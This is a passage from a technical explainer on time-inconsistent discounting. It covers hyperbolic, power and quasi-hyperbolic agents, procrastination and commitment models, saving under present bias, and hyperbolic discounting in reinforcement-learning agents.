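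The explanation is right about the direction, but the formula does not predict a change at step 100. At its first step, an agent with p = 1.01 has almost the same weights as a hyperbolic agent with κ = 1. Going now is worth 164 and never going is worth 10, so an exact agent sets out at once and earns 33,000. It has even more reason to set out at every later return to the start. An exact agent sets out at the first step for every p below about 2.44, and p would have to be around 100 to keep it at the small reward for 100 steps.

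Search error doesn't seem to explain this result. A power agent's weights shrink as it ages, so the differences between plans shrink too. Before any rescaling, the gain from going now rather than one step later is about 20 at step 1 and less than 0.1 at step 100. Lamont and colleagues raised the number of samples and lowered C because the weights become so small. The search should therefore have worked less well as the agent aged, but the agent they describe went wrong at the beginning and did well at the end. The published accounts give no cause for this result either.

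With a larger p, an exact agent does go through a short-sighted stage. Suppose p = 5, the current step has weight 1, and we ignore the small rewards that follow the large one. At step 3, going for the large reward immediately is worth 7.4, and taking one more small reward first is worth 8.1. At step 4, the values are 17.3 and 14.2. The agent therefore takes three small rewards and stays on the long route from then on, without the back-and-forth stage that Lamont and colleagues saw. It earns 32,012 in 200 steps.

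The power agent and the postponing hyperbolic agent both begin by taking 4 and intending to go later, but the power agent follows through. With a search depth of at least 9, it plans from the first step to set out at step 4.

With a depth of 7, which Lamont and colleagues used, the agent also sets out at step 4, but its earlier plans differ. At step 1, the search is too short to include the large reward that the agent would reach by setting out at step 4, and the agent plans to take only small rewards. At step 2, it plans to set out at step 3. At step 3, it takes another 4 and plans to set out at step 4. The test for time-inconsistent actions would flag the action at step 3, although power discounting is time-consistent. A count of broken plans can therefore depend on how short the search is as well as on the shape of the discount function.

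### How sharp is the switch?

Lamont and colleagues' totals suggest a sharp switch, because almost every exponential and hyperbolic run ended at either 792 or 33,000. The environment makes this split likely, because it has no reward between the small one and the large one, and repeating the choice 200 times multiplies the difference.

The settings are also too far apart to show how abrupt each change is. When κ is varied, the reported change happens between 1.6 and 2.0, with one run in between. When γ is varied, it happens between 0.4 and 0.6. A transition that filled most of either interval would look the same as a much narrower one. The exact calculation resolves this because it puts each switch at a single value. The mixed behaviour at γ = 0.5 comes from a search that does not always find the better plan.

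Noise can help a hyperbolic agent, because its postponement depends on choosing the slightly better plan every time. For any κ between 8.13 and about 20.8, an agent that has taken one step along the loop, by accident or because someone pushed it, prefers to carry on to the end. If an agent with κ = 10 sets out by mistake in one out of twenty decisions at the start and makes no other errors, it earns 43 per step on average, compared with 4 for an agent that plans perfectly.

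The exponential and hyperbolic switches also differ in how much the agent loses by its own standards. The exponential agent loses nothing when it switches at γ ≈ 0.36, because going round the loop and staying are both worth 6.3 to it.

At κ = 8.13, the hyperbolic agent's two tied plans are each worth 24.3. Just above this κ, the agent carries out neither plan. It instead takes a small reward at every step, and ten of these are worth only 5.3 by its first-step discount weights. As κ rises past 8.13, the value of the agent's best plan changes smoothly, but the value of its behaviour drops by almost four fifths. The agent would avoid this loss if it could commit to either plan.

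## What does postponement cost, and can foresight prevent it?

The simulated agent that never set out round the loop assumed at every step that it would set out at the next one. It was naive, meaning that it assumed it would follow its present plan, whereas a sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. The two can behave very differently even with identical discount weights.

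### The parcel

In 1991 the economist George Akerlof described how he put off sending a parcel day after day for months, until a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. Kleinberg and Oren (2014) model this in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*. The parcel must be sent within n days. Sending it takes a one-time effort c, and each day until it arrives adds a loss of x. If the parcel spends h days in transit, sending it on day t brings the total to c + (t+h)x, so it is best to send it on the first day.

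Now give the agent quasi-hyperbolic weights with δ = 1, so that it marks down all later costs by the same factor β. This is equivalent to multiplying the immediate cost by b = 1/β and leaving later costs alone. On day t, the agent compares

sending today, at bc + (t+h)x, with sending tomorrow, at c + (t+1+h)x.

Waiting looks better when

(b − 1)c > x.

This condition does not depend on the day t, so if the agent waits today, it will also wait tomorrow. It sends the parcel on the last possible day.

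With c = 10 and x = 1, the agent waits if b is above 1.1, or equivalently if β is below about 0.91. An agent with β = 0.92 sends the parcel on day 1, but one with β = 0.90 and a 30-day limit sends it on day 30 and loses 29, almost three times the cost of sending it. On each of the previous 29 days, it believed waiting would save 0.11.

(The calculation does not inflate the cost of the current day's delay. If the agent inflates that too, the critical β is 0.90.)

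A hyperbolic agent with p = 1 also postpones if its steepness κ is above x/(c − x), or about 0.11 here. But it may plan a longer wait than the quasi-hyperbolic agent, which always intends to send the parcel tomorrow. With κ = 0.3, it intends to send the parcel in six days, and a day later it still intends to send it in six days.

### Postponement in larger tasks

Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a network in which each node is a stage of progress and each edge is a step with a cost. No route returns to a node it has left. At every node, a naive agent considers each route to the goal and adds the cost of the next edge to β times the total cost of the remaining edges. It takes the first edge of the route with the lowest sum, then recalculates.

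In one example, an agent with β = 0.5 counts the next edge at full cost and every later edge at half. It can take three routes, whose edges cost 16, 2 and 2 on the first, 8, 8 and 8 on the second, and 8, 2 and 16 on the third. The second and third routes begin with the same edge. The three routes appear to cost 18, 16 and 17, so the agent sets out on the second. After one edge, the rest of the second route appears to cost 12 and the rest of the third 10, so the agent switches to the third. Its total cost is 26, although the first route would have cost 20.

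The loss can be far larger if the task becomes harder with time. Suppose the only drawback of waiting is that the effort required grows each day by a factor slightly below 1/β. Tomorrow's effort, multiplied by β, is then always slightly less than today's, so the agent waits until it has no choice. With β = 0.9 and effort that rises by 10 percent a day, an agent that waits 50 days must put in about 117 times the original effort.

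Kleinberg and Oren prove that waste on this scale requires a structure like the one in the parcel story. If the ratio of the agent's cost to the lowest possible cost grows exponentially with the number of nodes, the network must contain a large fan, which is a chain of nodes each linked to a common hub. We may have to merge groups of connected nodes into single points to find the fan, but its size must be at least a fixed fraction of the network's.

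The proof tracks the lowest cost of reaching the goal from each node on the agent's path. A single step can raise this cost by at most a factor of 1/β, because otherwise the agent would have preferred the cheapest route even in its own biased calculation. The cost must therefore rise through many levels to become exponentially large. From the last node the agent visits on each level, a cheapest route leads to the goal without touching the agent's path again. The path forms the chain of the fan, and these routes form its links to the hub. An agent can waste this much only by passing up a long series of these routes.

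They also show that as β varies from 0 to 1, the number of different paths the agent takes through a network of n nodes is at most of order n². At any node, the apparent cost of an edge is its own cost plus β times the lowest cost from its far end, so plotting it against β gives a straight line. The agent chooses the edge whose line is lowest, and each line is lowest over at most one unbroken range of β. When a rise in β changes the path, the first edge to be replaced has reached the end of its range and is never chosen again. Each change of path therefore uses up an edge, so there cannot be more paths than edges. A network of 10 nodes has at most 45 edges, which limits the agent to 45 paths.

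Some networks do reach the order of n² paths. Even so, the changes are more orderly under present bias than under exponential discounting. As β rises, a naive agent never goes back to an edge it has given up, whereas an exponential agent may return to a plan it had dropped as γ rises.

### A bias that changes from day to day

The parcel model predicts that an agent either acts at once or waits until the last day, but most people fall somewhere in between. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) explains this with a model in which the agent's bias b is drawn at random each day from a fixed distribution. In the paper's examples, b is 3 with probability two thirds and 1 with probability one third. When b is 1, the agent judges costs correctly.

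Such an agent sends the parcel on its first unbiased day. If the deadline is far away, this takes three days on average, which costs the agent only 2 more than sending the parcel at once.

Good days help less when the cost of the task grows quickly. Gravin and colleagues describe a student whose homework doubles in difficulty each day after the lecture. The student waits whenever b is 3. The average wait is again short, but the rare long waits add so much that they account for most of the average cost. With 20 days to finish, the expected cost is about 472 times the cost on the first day. If the difficulty rose by 40 percent a day instead, the expected cost would never exceed five times the first-day cost, however late the deadline.

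The damage therefore depends on whether delay makes the remaining task harder. Gravin and colleagues prove that if the minimum cost of finishing never exceeds its starting value, the expected cost is at most proportional to the number of days, whatever the distribution of the bias b. If the remaining cost never rises from one day to the next, and unbiased days occur with some fixed probability, the expected cost stays within a constant multiple of the minimum. This second guarantee doesn't hold for an agent with the same bias every day.

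### Giving up halfway

A naive agent may also begin a task and then abandon it. Kleinberg and Oren describe a task with two steps, which cost 1 and 4, and a reward of 7 at the end. The agent has β = 0.5, so it halves future costs and rewards. At the start, the task appears to cost 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward appears to be worth 3.5, so the agent takes the first step. The second step then costs the full 4, while the reward is still in the future and counts as only 3.5, so the agent quits.

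For this task, an agent with β below 1/3 never starts, and one with β above 4/7 finishes and gains 2. An agent with β between these values starts but doesn't finish, and loses 1. The most short-sighted agents therefore do better than the moderately short-sighted ones, because they don't start.

All these calculations set δ to 1, so rewards in five days and in a year have the same weight. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2025) drop this assumption for tasks in which the agent must make a certain amount of progress by a deadline to earn a reward. Doubling the progress made in one step more than doubles the effort, so spreading the work out reduces the total effort. For every δ, they find a critical β below which some combination of goal and reward makes the agent give up midway. An agent with a β above it either finishes the task or never starts it.

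The critical β is easy to calculate for two steps when the cost is the square of the progress made. The agent starts if the goal is small enough for the whole task to look worthwhile, and continues if the remaining work looks worthwhile at the second step. Some goals pass the first test and fail the second exactly when

β(1 + βδ) < 1.

The critical β is 0.62 when δ = 1, 0.64 when δ = 0.9, and 0.73 when δ = 0.5. An agent with β = 0.7 therefore never quits midway if δ is 1, but may do so if δ is 0.5. An agent with β = 1 never meets the condition for quitting midway, which fits the rule that exponential agents do not abandon their plans.

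δ also affects how someone else can best motivate the agent. Akagi and Kurashima consider "exploitative" rewards, which are attached to goals that the agent will never reach. A naive agent may work towards such a goal for some time, give up and receive nothing, and still make more progress than it would towards any goal it could reach. They point out the ethical problem, and find that the trick works best when β is small and δ is large. A small β makes the agent misjudge its later effort, while a large δ keeps the distant reward attractive.

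If the total reward is split into instalments, the instalments should be more frequent when δ is smaller. Field studies estimate β at roughly 0.5 to 0.9 and δ at 0.90 to 0.99, and within these ranges the best schedule is very sensitive to δ.

Such advice may not apply to hyperbolic agents. Akagi and Kurashima compare their results with an earlier continuous-time model of the same kind of task, which uses the weight 1/(1+κd). In that model, steep discounting also leads to abandonment, but exploitative rewards never help and dividing the reward as finely as possible is always best. They do not know exactly why the models disagree, but suggest it is possibly because κ controls both short-term and long-term patience, whereas β and δ control them separately.

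### Planning against one's later selves

Lattimore and Hutter treat a sophisticated agent as a series of players in a game, one for each step. Each player chooses one action and wants the highest total reward according to its own step's weights. If the game has a last step, backward induction solves it by working out what the last player will do, then what the player before it will do given that choice, and so on back to the start.

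In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at the second step and finish, or take 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. The first player's weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the three plans are worth 8, 5 and 9. A naive agent continues because it expects 9. But the second player's weights for the two remaining steps are 3 and 1, so taking the 3 immediately is worth 9 and waiting is worth 6. The naive agent therefore takes the 3, which completes the plan worth 5 to the first player. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4 at the first step, which is worth 8.

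If the tempting reward at the second step were 1 instead of 3, the second player would choose to wait, so the sophisticated agent would continue and obtain 9. Lowering a reward therefore makes a route more attractive, which cannot happen for an agent that maximises a weighted sum of rewards with fixed weights. Lattimore and Hutter use these two cases to prove that sophisticated behaviour is not always equivalent to maximising rewards under some other discount function.

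A solution to the game is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player could gain, at any step and after any history, by changing only its own action. A game with no last step may have several such equilibria.

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the harm of postponement with an agent that cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about later steps. The agent can end the game at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. A naive agent always prefers the slightly larger reward at the next step, so it waits forever and receives nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step and collects 3/4.

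A sophisticated agent with the two-step horizon will wait only if it expects to stop at the next step. If it expects to wait again, the reward lies beyond its horizon, so it stops now. This leaves two equilibria. The agent either stops at odd steps, collecting 1/2 immediately, or stops at even steps, collecting 2/3 at the second step. The agent at the first step would do better under the second equilibrium and can bring it about by waiting, provided the agent at the second step expects the same equilibrium.

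Similar reasoning would get the simulated postponer with κ = 10 round its loop, because it values setting out now more than setting out two steps later.

Lattimore and Hutter remark that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth rarely seem to delay endlessly like this, presumably because most games do not offer a slightly better reward for each move the program waits.

### Does an equilibrium always exist, and can an agent find it?

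Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium exists for any set of discount weights, assuming finitely many possible actions and observations, bounded rewards, and a remaining discounted reward that approaches zero. They first cut off all rewards after some step, which makes the game finite, and solve it by backward induction. They then move the cut-off later and later. Some of the resulting policies agree with one another on more and more of the early steps, and the policy they approach is an equilibrium of the full game.

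This proves that the policy exists but doesn't show how to compute it. There may also be several equilibria, which can differ in value, and the proof doesn't determine which one the agent should follow. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use time-consistent weights. A sophisticated agent must also know exactly what its weights will be at every later step.

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure for a narrower case. The agent discounts exponentially at each step, but its discount factor may change between steps, as when a person becomes more patient with age. If the factor approaches a limit that is not a critical value, it eventually stays within one of the intervals between critical values, so the same policies are optimal at every step from some step T onwards. The procedure fixes one of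 these policies for every step from T and finds the earlier choices by backward induction.

If the limit is itself a critical value, the optimal policy may keep switching no matter how close the discount factor gets to it. Gan and colleagues handle this by accepting approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its action.

In one example, the first player has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later players have 0.8. An agent with a constant factor of 0.1 would stay where it is, and one with a constant factor of 0.8 would move to a second state. The first player does neither, because it knows that if it stays, the next player will move to the second state and earn nothing on the way. It instead takes a reward of 4 and goes to a third state, which pays 3 at every step afterwards.

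Finding an equilibrium can be very hard. Gan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide in polynomial time whether some equilibrium begins with a given action, even if the discount factor changes only once, from γ to 0. This is because a short description can specify a very late change. Thirty binary digits are enough to place the change a billion steps away, and the first action may depend on everything that happens before then. With a constant discount factor, an algorithm can find an optimal policy in polynomial time.

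### When does foresight help?

Foresight helps with the parcel. With c = 10, x = 1 and β = 0.8, sending the parcel today feels as bad as a later cost of 12.5. The agent would rather wait one day at a cost of 11, or two days at a cost of 12, but not three days at a cost of 13. It therefore sends the parcel today only if it would otherwise wait at least three more days.

With a 30-day limit, the sophisticated agent knows that it would send the parcel on day 30. It would therefore also send it on day 27, day 24, and so on back to day 3. So it sends the parcel on day 3 and loses 2, while a naive agent with the same β loses 29. With a 31-day limit, the sophisticated agent would send it on day 1. Without a limit, there are three equilibria of this form, one for each of the first three days.

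When the reward is immediate and the cost of acting early comes later, foresight can make the outcome worse. Suppose a bottle of wine would give its owner 6 units of pleasure this year, 9 next year, 14 the year after and 22 in the fourth year, and the owner has β = 0.6 and δ = 1. A patient owner waits for the 22. A naive owner plans to wait too, since the 22 is discounted to 13.2, still more than the 6 available now. In the third year, however, the naive owner drinks the wine because the 14 available immediately exceeds 13.2.

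A sophisticated owner knows that they will drink the wine by the third year at the latest. In the second year, they would therefore choose between 9 immediately and 14 a year later, which they would discount to 8.4, so they would drink it then. In the first year, the choice is therefore between 6 immediately and 9 a year later, which they discount to 5.4, so they drink the wine immediately and get 6. They would have more reason to wait if they believed they would resist later.

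In 1999, the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin found that sophistication reduces the tendency to put off unpleasant tasks but strengthens the tendency to take pleasures too soon.

Whether people who understand their present bias save more than those who don't depends on how strongly they dislike uneven consumption, as Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) show in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?* The parameter θ in the utility function c^(1−θ)/(1−θ) measures this dislike, with θ = 1 standing for logarithmic utility. In a model with a fixed stock of wealth and a known final period, the sophisticated agent, who understands her bias, saves a larger fraction of her wealth than the naive one when θ is above 1 and a smaller fraction when θ is below 1. This holds for every discount function that makes the agent inconsistent, except in the last two periods, when both agents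 behave the same way.

Foresight has two opposing effects on saving. The sophisticated agent knows that her later self will spend too much of whatever she saves, which makes saving less worthwhile. But that overspending also leaves too little for the end, which makes extra savings more valuable. With logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel, as the economist Robert Pollak found in 1968. The hyperbolic consumer who planned to divide a stock of 110 into 60, 30 and 20 would therefore use 60 in the first period even if she knew that she would change the rest of the plan.

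With θ = 2, that consumer would use only 0.07 less in the first period if he were sophisticated. But Groneck and colleagues calculate that the difference over a whole life can be large for plausible values of θ. Their rule no longer holds with uncertain wages or a borrowing limit, because spending is then no longer a fixed fraction of wealth.

### Commitment

Strotz distinguished two ways for an agent to deal with later selves whose preferences conflict with its current ones. It can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow, as the sophisticated agents above do, or it can commit itself by removing options in advance.

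In Lattimore and Hutter's example with the values 8, 5 and 9, removing the tempting reward of 3 at the second step would raise the value the first player can obtain from 8 to 9. Its immediate reward has a weight of 2, so it would give up as much as half a unit of that reward to remove the temptation. A naive agent would gain more from this commitment, since it would otherwise end up with 5, but it would give up nothing because it already expects 9.

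A naive agent may therefore need someone else to restrict its choices. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = 0.5 who must complete two projects in a three-week course. A week with no project takes her 1 unit of effort, a week with one project takes 4, and a week with both takes 9. Completing the course is worth 16, which she discounts to 8.

In the first week, the student does nothing and plans to do one project in each of the remaining weeks. In the second week, doing one project now and one later seems to cost 4 + 2 = 6, while doing both in the third week seems to cost 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits again. In the third week, doing both projects would cost 9 immediately, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she completes the course at a total cost of 9.

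Removing options never helps a time-consistent agent, and it can harm a naive one. Kleinberg and Oren point out that an agent may need to see options that it will never use. Their network with three routes shows this. Suppose the goal carries a reward of 33, which the agent with β = 0.5 counts as 16.5. The agent sets out because the second route looks like 16, which is less than 16.5. It then switches to the third route and finishes with a gain of 33 − 26 = 7. If someone removed the second route to prevent the change of plan, the best remaining route would look like 17 and the agent would never start.

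Commitment can also work by delaying access to the tempting option. In Laibson's 1997 model, consumers can hold part of their wealth in an asset that pays out one period after they decide to sell it. The delay protects this wealth from sudden temptation, unless lenders let them borrow against it.

### Sudden jumps in saving

Foresight can also cause abrupt changes. Suppose a consumer lives for three periods and has logarithmic utility and quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. She starts with some wealth, earns no interest, and receives an income of 10 in the third period, which she cannot borrow against.

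In the second period, she spends all her savings if they are below 20, because she prefers to rely on the income later. If she has more than 20, she saves some for the third period. In the first period, a sophisticated consumer takes this second-period behavior into account, while a naive one ignores it.

| Initial wealth | Saved by naive consumer | Saved by sophisticated consumer | Spent by sophisticated consumer |
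|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 54 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| 55 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| 60 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |

The naive consumer's saving rises smoothly with her wealth, but the sophisticated consumer's saving jumps from 18 to 22 at a wealth of about 54.2. A sophisticated consumer just above that level therefore spends 4 less than one just below it.

The jump comes from the change in her second-period behaviour. She spends all of an extra unit of savings in the second period if she has saved less than 20, but keeps part of it for the third period if she has saved more. Her first-period self would rather she spent that part in the third period, so the value of saving another unit rises suddenly by a third at 20. Saving exactly 20 is therefore never best, and she saves either clearly less or clearly more.

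A small change in β has the same effect. With wealth of 54, the sophisticated consumer saves 18.0 when β is 0.50 and 22.3 when β is 0.51. The critical value of β lies between these two and is like those for γ and κ, except that the options here are continuous. She could save any amount between 18 and 22, but she finds those amounts unattractive because of what she predicts she will choose later.

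In longer models, a jump in one period can cause further jumps in earlier periods. Christopher Harris and David Laibson found in 2001 that when consumers have uncertain income and a borrowing limit, their spending can rise and fall erratically with wealth if β is well below 1. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found in 2003 that if the consumer has no last period, there is a continuum of equilibria, so two identical consumers in the same situation could make different decisions.

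Some of this irregularity may come from how economists divide time in their models. Groneck and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Laibson and Peter Maxted that the erratic patterns disappear from a standard saving model if each time step is shorter than about two weeks. A model with yearly steps treats spending at any point in the year as an immediate temptation.

Cao and Werning (2018), in *Saving and Dissaving with Hyperbolic Discounting*, show that under certain conditions the consumer either saves at every level of wealth or runs her wealth down at every level, and that she does the same one in every equilibrium in which her choices depend only on her current wealth. Which she does depends on whether the interest rate is above a threshold that involves only her impatience. They point out that this partly answers Krusell and Smith's concern, because the direction of saving is determinate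 even if the exact amounts are not.

With logarithmic utility and no other income, there is an equilibrium in which the consumer spends the same fraction of her wealth every year, and her wealth grows if the interest rate is above (1−δ)/(βδ). For δ = 0.96 and an interest rate of 6 percent, the critical β is about 0.694. With β = 0.70, her wealth grows by about 0.04 percent a year, without limit. With β = 0.69, it shrinks by about 0.04 percent a year, eventually to almost nothing. The difference would take centuries to become large.

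Whether a consumer saves or runs down her wealth can also depend on how much she already has. Cao and Werning, in *Dynamic Savings Choices with Disagreements*, allow the conflict between present and later selves to vary with spending. If the conflict weakens as spending rises, the consumer can face a poverty trap, running down her wealth when she is poor and saving when she is rich. Two consumers with the same preferences can then diverge because one started above a critical level of wealth and the other below it.

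## Can an agent discount hyperbolically without changing its mind?

An agent with hyperbolic weights keeps to its plans if its steepness κ falls at the right rate as time passes, as power discounting shows. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, gave a reason for hyperbolic weights under which κ falls at that rate.

### Discounting for an unknown risk

Suppose an agent is perfectly patient but may lose a future reward before it arrives. The hazard rate λ is the chance of loss per unit of time, given that the reward has survived so far. If λ is constant and the agent knows it, the reward survives to delay d with probability e^(−λd). An agent that maximises its expected reward weights the reward by this probability, so it discounts exponentially with discount factor γ = e^(−λ).

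In Sozou's model, λ is constant but the agent does not know it. The agent starts with an exponential prior, a probability distribution with density (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) and mean κ. To find the weight at delay d, it averages the survival probability over all possible hazard rates:

∫ (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) · e^(−λd) dλ = 1/(1+κd), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

This is the hyperbolic discount function with p = 1, and its steepness, κ, is the hazard rate that the agent expects at the start. With κ = 0.25 per day, the agent estimates a 20 percent risk of losing the reward on the first day. If the reward is still there after ten days, the hazard rate is probably low, so the agent estimates a risk of only 6.7 percent on the eleventh day.

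Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, gives a simpler example in which some promises are always kept and the rest never are. If a share r of promises is never kept, every future reward loses a share r of its value, however long the delay. If the agent also discounts exponentially by a factor δ per period, the weights are 1, (1−r)δ, (1−r)δ² and so on. These are quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 1 − r, so an agent that expects 40 percent of promises to be broken has β = 0.6.

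### An agent that learns from survival

The agent's beliefs should change as time passes without a loss. After τ steps, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by e^(−λτ), the probability of surviving that long at hazard rate λ. The result is again an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen to

κ/(1+κτ).

The agent's weights are therefore still hyperbolic, with this lower steepness. They are also a rescaling of the original weights, because

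1 / (1 + d·κ/(1+κτ)) = (1+κτ) × 1/(1+κ(τ+d)).

The factor 1+κτ is the same for every remaining date, which is the condition for time consistency.

The table compares a learner with an agent that goes back to κ = 0.25 every day. Both choose between 100 on day 12 and 110 on day 13.

| Day | Learner's κ | Learner: 100 | Learner: 110 | Fixed κ: 100 | Fixed κ: 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
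| 6 | 0.10 | 62.5 | 64.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 9 | 0.077 | 81.3 | 84.1 | 57.1 | 55.0 |
| 12 | 0.0625 | 100.0 | 103.5 | 100.0 | 88.0 |

The two agents have identical weights on day 0. The learner values the 110 about 3.5 percent more than the 100 on every day, and on day 12 its steepness is well below the 0.1 at which it would take the 100. The other agent switches to the 100 after day 6.

The learner's response to a new offer does depend on when the offer arrives. On day 0, it would take 100 immediately over 110 a day later, but on day 12 it would wait. It is time consistent but not time invariant, just like the power-discounting agent, whose discounting is a special case of the learner's. A gamma prior with shape p gives the weights 1/(1+κd)^p, and κ falls with survival as before. If κ is 1 at the first step, it is 1/t at calendar step t, which is the steepness of a power-discounting agent.

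Halevy proves that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule is time-consistent exactly when its impatience, apart from the risk, is exponential. This holds for any prior and any pattern of risk. So no belief about such risks could justify using the same hyperbola at every step. If an agent thought that a new hazard rate was drawn independently from the prior each day, every day would carry the same 20 percent risk, and the agent should discount exponentially with γ = 0.8.

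Sozou's model therefore explains why someone's choices on a single day are more patient when both rewards are far away, but not why that person, having planned to wait, would later take the smaller reward. Collins makes this point in *Evolution and irrationality* about a choice between wine on day 30 and more wine on day 31. The model doesn't explain a switch to the earlier wine because by day 30 the chooser has watched the hazard for a month.

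Dasgupta and Maskin raise a similar objection in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*. Their example is a choice between spending seven hours on a tax return on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Many people prefer the earlier date in February but the later one as April approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that a learner would instead become more determined to do the work on 1 April, because the hazard rate it expects has fallen. In fact, its preference would stay exactly as strong, because in February it already compares the two dates on the assumption that the task will still exist on 1 April.

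### Reversals that pay

Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation, in which the agent is unsure when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and crows may strip both before the fruit ripens. Either fruit may also ripen early.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen by day 10, while the blackberries are worth 125 and should ripen by day 20. The crows come at a constant rate of 5 percent a day. Seen from the start, each fruit has a 4 percent chance of ripening on any given day before its expected date. As long as nothing has ripened and no crows have come, the bird's expected payoffs are as follows.

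| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.9 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| just before 10 | 100.0 | 90.9 |

The bird starts at the blackberries and moves to the raspberries soon after day 5. Much of the blackberries' appeal was the chance that they would ripen early, and each day without ripe fruit reduces that chance. The raspberries' chance of ripening early falls too, but this matters less because they are worth less.

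The bird benefits from this preference reversal and would refuse on day 0 to commit to the blackberries. The reversal is also time-consistent, since the bird could have planned from the start to move if nothing had ripened by then.

Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals evolved an urge to switch to the nearer reward because switching is usually the better choice. An animal can see roughly how large a reward is and when to expect it, but not how likely it is to come early. If the date is certain, the same urge makes the animal abandon the better option. Dasgupta and Maskin expect an animal that meets such a choice repeatedly to learn to block its own later switch. Their explanation requires some restrictions on when the rewards could arrive early. If only the nearer reward could arrive early during some period, the passing of that period would make the nearer reward less attractive rather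 than more.

### A hyperbola made of exponentials

Sozou's average over hazard rates is also an average over discount factors. Substituting γ = e^(−λ) gives

1/(1+κd) = ∫ (1/κ)γ^(1/κ−1) · γ^d dγ, with γ running from 0 to 1.

For κ = 1, the density is uniform, so a tenth of it belongs to discount factors above 0.9. That share is 34 percent for κ = 0.25 and 88 percent for κ = 0.05. The hyperbola flattens out at long delays because nearly all the remaining weight then comes from discount factors near 1.

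The formula lets programs that learn by trial and error use hyperbolic discounting. Temporal-difference learning uses a constant γ to link the value of one state to the value of the next, and a hyperbola has no such constant. But a policy's hyperbolic value is the average of its exponentially discounted values for different γ, weighted by the density above, and a program can learn each of these values by temporal-difference learning.

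In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Fedus, Gelada and colleagues built an agent on this principle. One neural network processes the agent's observations, and small separate outputs estimate the values under each of a finite set of discount factors. The agent weights and sums these estimates, then picks the action with the highest total. In 2009, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish had approximated hyperbolic discounting with a group of simple agents, each with its own discount factor, that voted on the action.

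Learning becomes unstable when γ is very close to 1, so the designer has to set a largest γ. This removes the discount factors that matter most at long delays. If the largest γ is 0.99 and κ is 0.05, the approximation's weight at delay 100 is only 30 percent of the correct one.

The averaging formula also assumes that all the exponential values are for the same policy. If each value were instead computed for the best policy under its own γ, the average would be too high. For example, when an agent with κ = 0.6 chooses between a reward of 4 now and 10 after three steps, the better plan is worth 4, but the average of the separately optimised values is about 5.1.

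#### Where did the method help?

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice between several paths. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. The agent trained with hyperbolic weights and no hazard. During testing, each episode had its own hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, and the agent received the reward only if it survived to the end of the path.

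The true value of path i is i/(1+0.05i²). The hyperbolic agent's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential agent. That agent used γ = 0.975, which lets it pick a best path but gives poor values for the others. For example, it would value a reward of 10 at the end of a 100-step path at 0.80 instead of the true 1.67. It would therefore choose badly if the best paths were closed.

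This test favours the hyperbolic agent, because the hazard rates came from the distribution that its weights assume. Fedus and colleagues also tried agents with the wrong κ. Doubling κ raised the error to 0.493, and halving it raised the error to 0.814, which is worse than the best exponential agent's. When the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent was only slightly ahead, with an error of 0.235 against 0.266.

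Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong learning agent for Atari video games. The hyperbolic version did better than the original in 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they built a version that learned the same set of values but chose its actions with a single γ. It performed nearly as well, so the improvement came mainly from learning several values at once, which probably helps the network represent the game more usefully. Choosing actions hyperbolically made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because these games have little of the varying, unknown risk that would make hyperbolic weights useful.

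The extra learning task didn't always help, either. In a follow-up test on ten games, it improved a simpler agent's performance in nine, but combining it with Rainbow's method of choosing which past experiences to learn from worsened performance in four.

The Atari agent uses the same κ throughout a game, so it is not a learner in Sozou's sense and can still reverse its preferences. In Pathworld, this does no harm because the agent chooses only once. In a longer task with a hidden hazard rate, the agent should lower κ as it survives. Fedus and colleagues mention another limitation, that danger often depends on what the agent does. A single discount function cannot represent a hazard that the agent can avoid.

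### Maximising the growth rate of wealth

In *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2020), Adamou, Berman and colleagues derive hyperbolic weights without assuming risk. Their agent picks the payment that makes its wealth grow faster. The result depends on whether wealth earns interest and on whether taking the earlier payment frees the agent to make its next decision sooner.

Suppose a freelancer can do only one job at a time and earns no interest. She can finish a job that pays S in t days or one that pays L in t + D days, and she compares the daily rates S/t and L/(t+D). Relative to the earlier payment, the later one has the weight

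t/(t+D) = 1/(1+D/t),

which is a hyperbola in the gap D with steepness 1/t. This steepness rises as the earlier payment comes closer, whereas the learner's falls with time.

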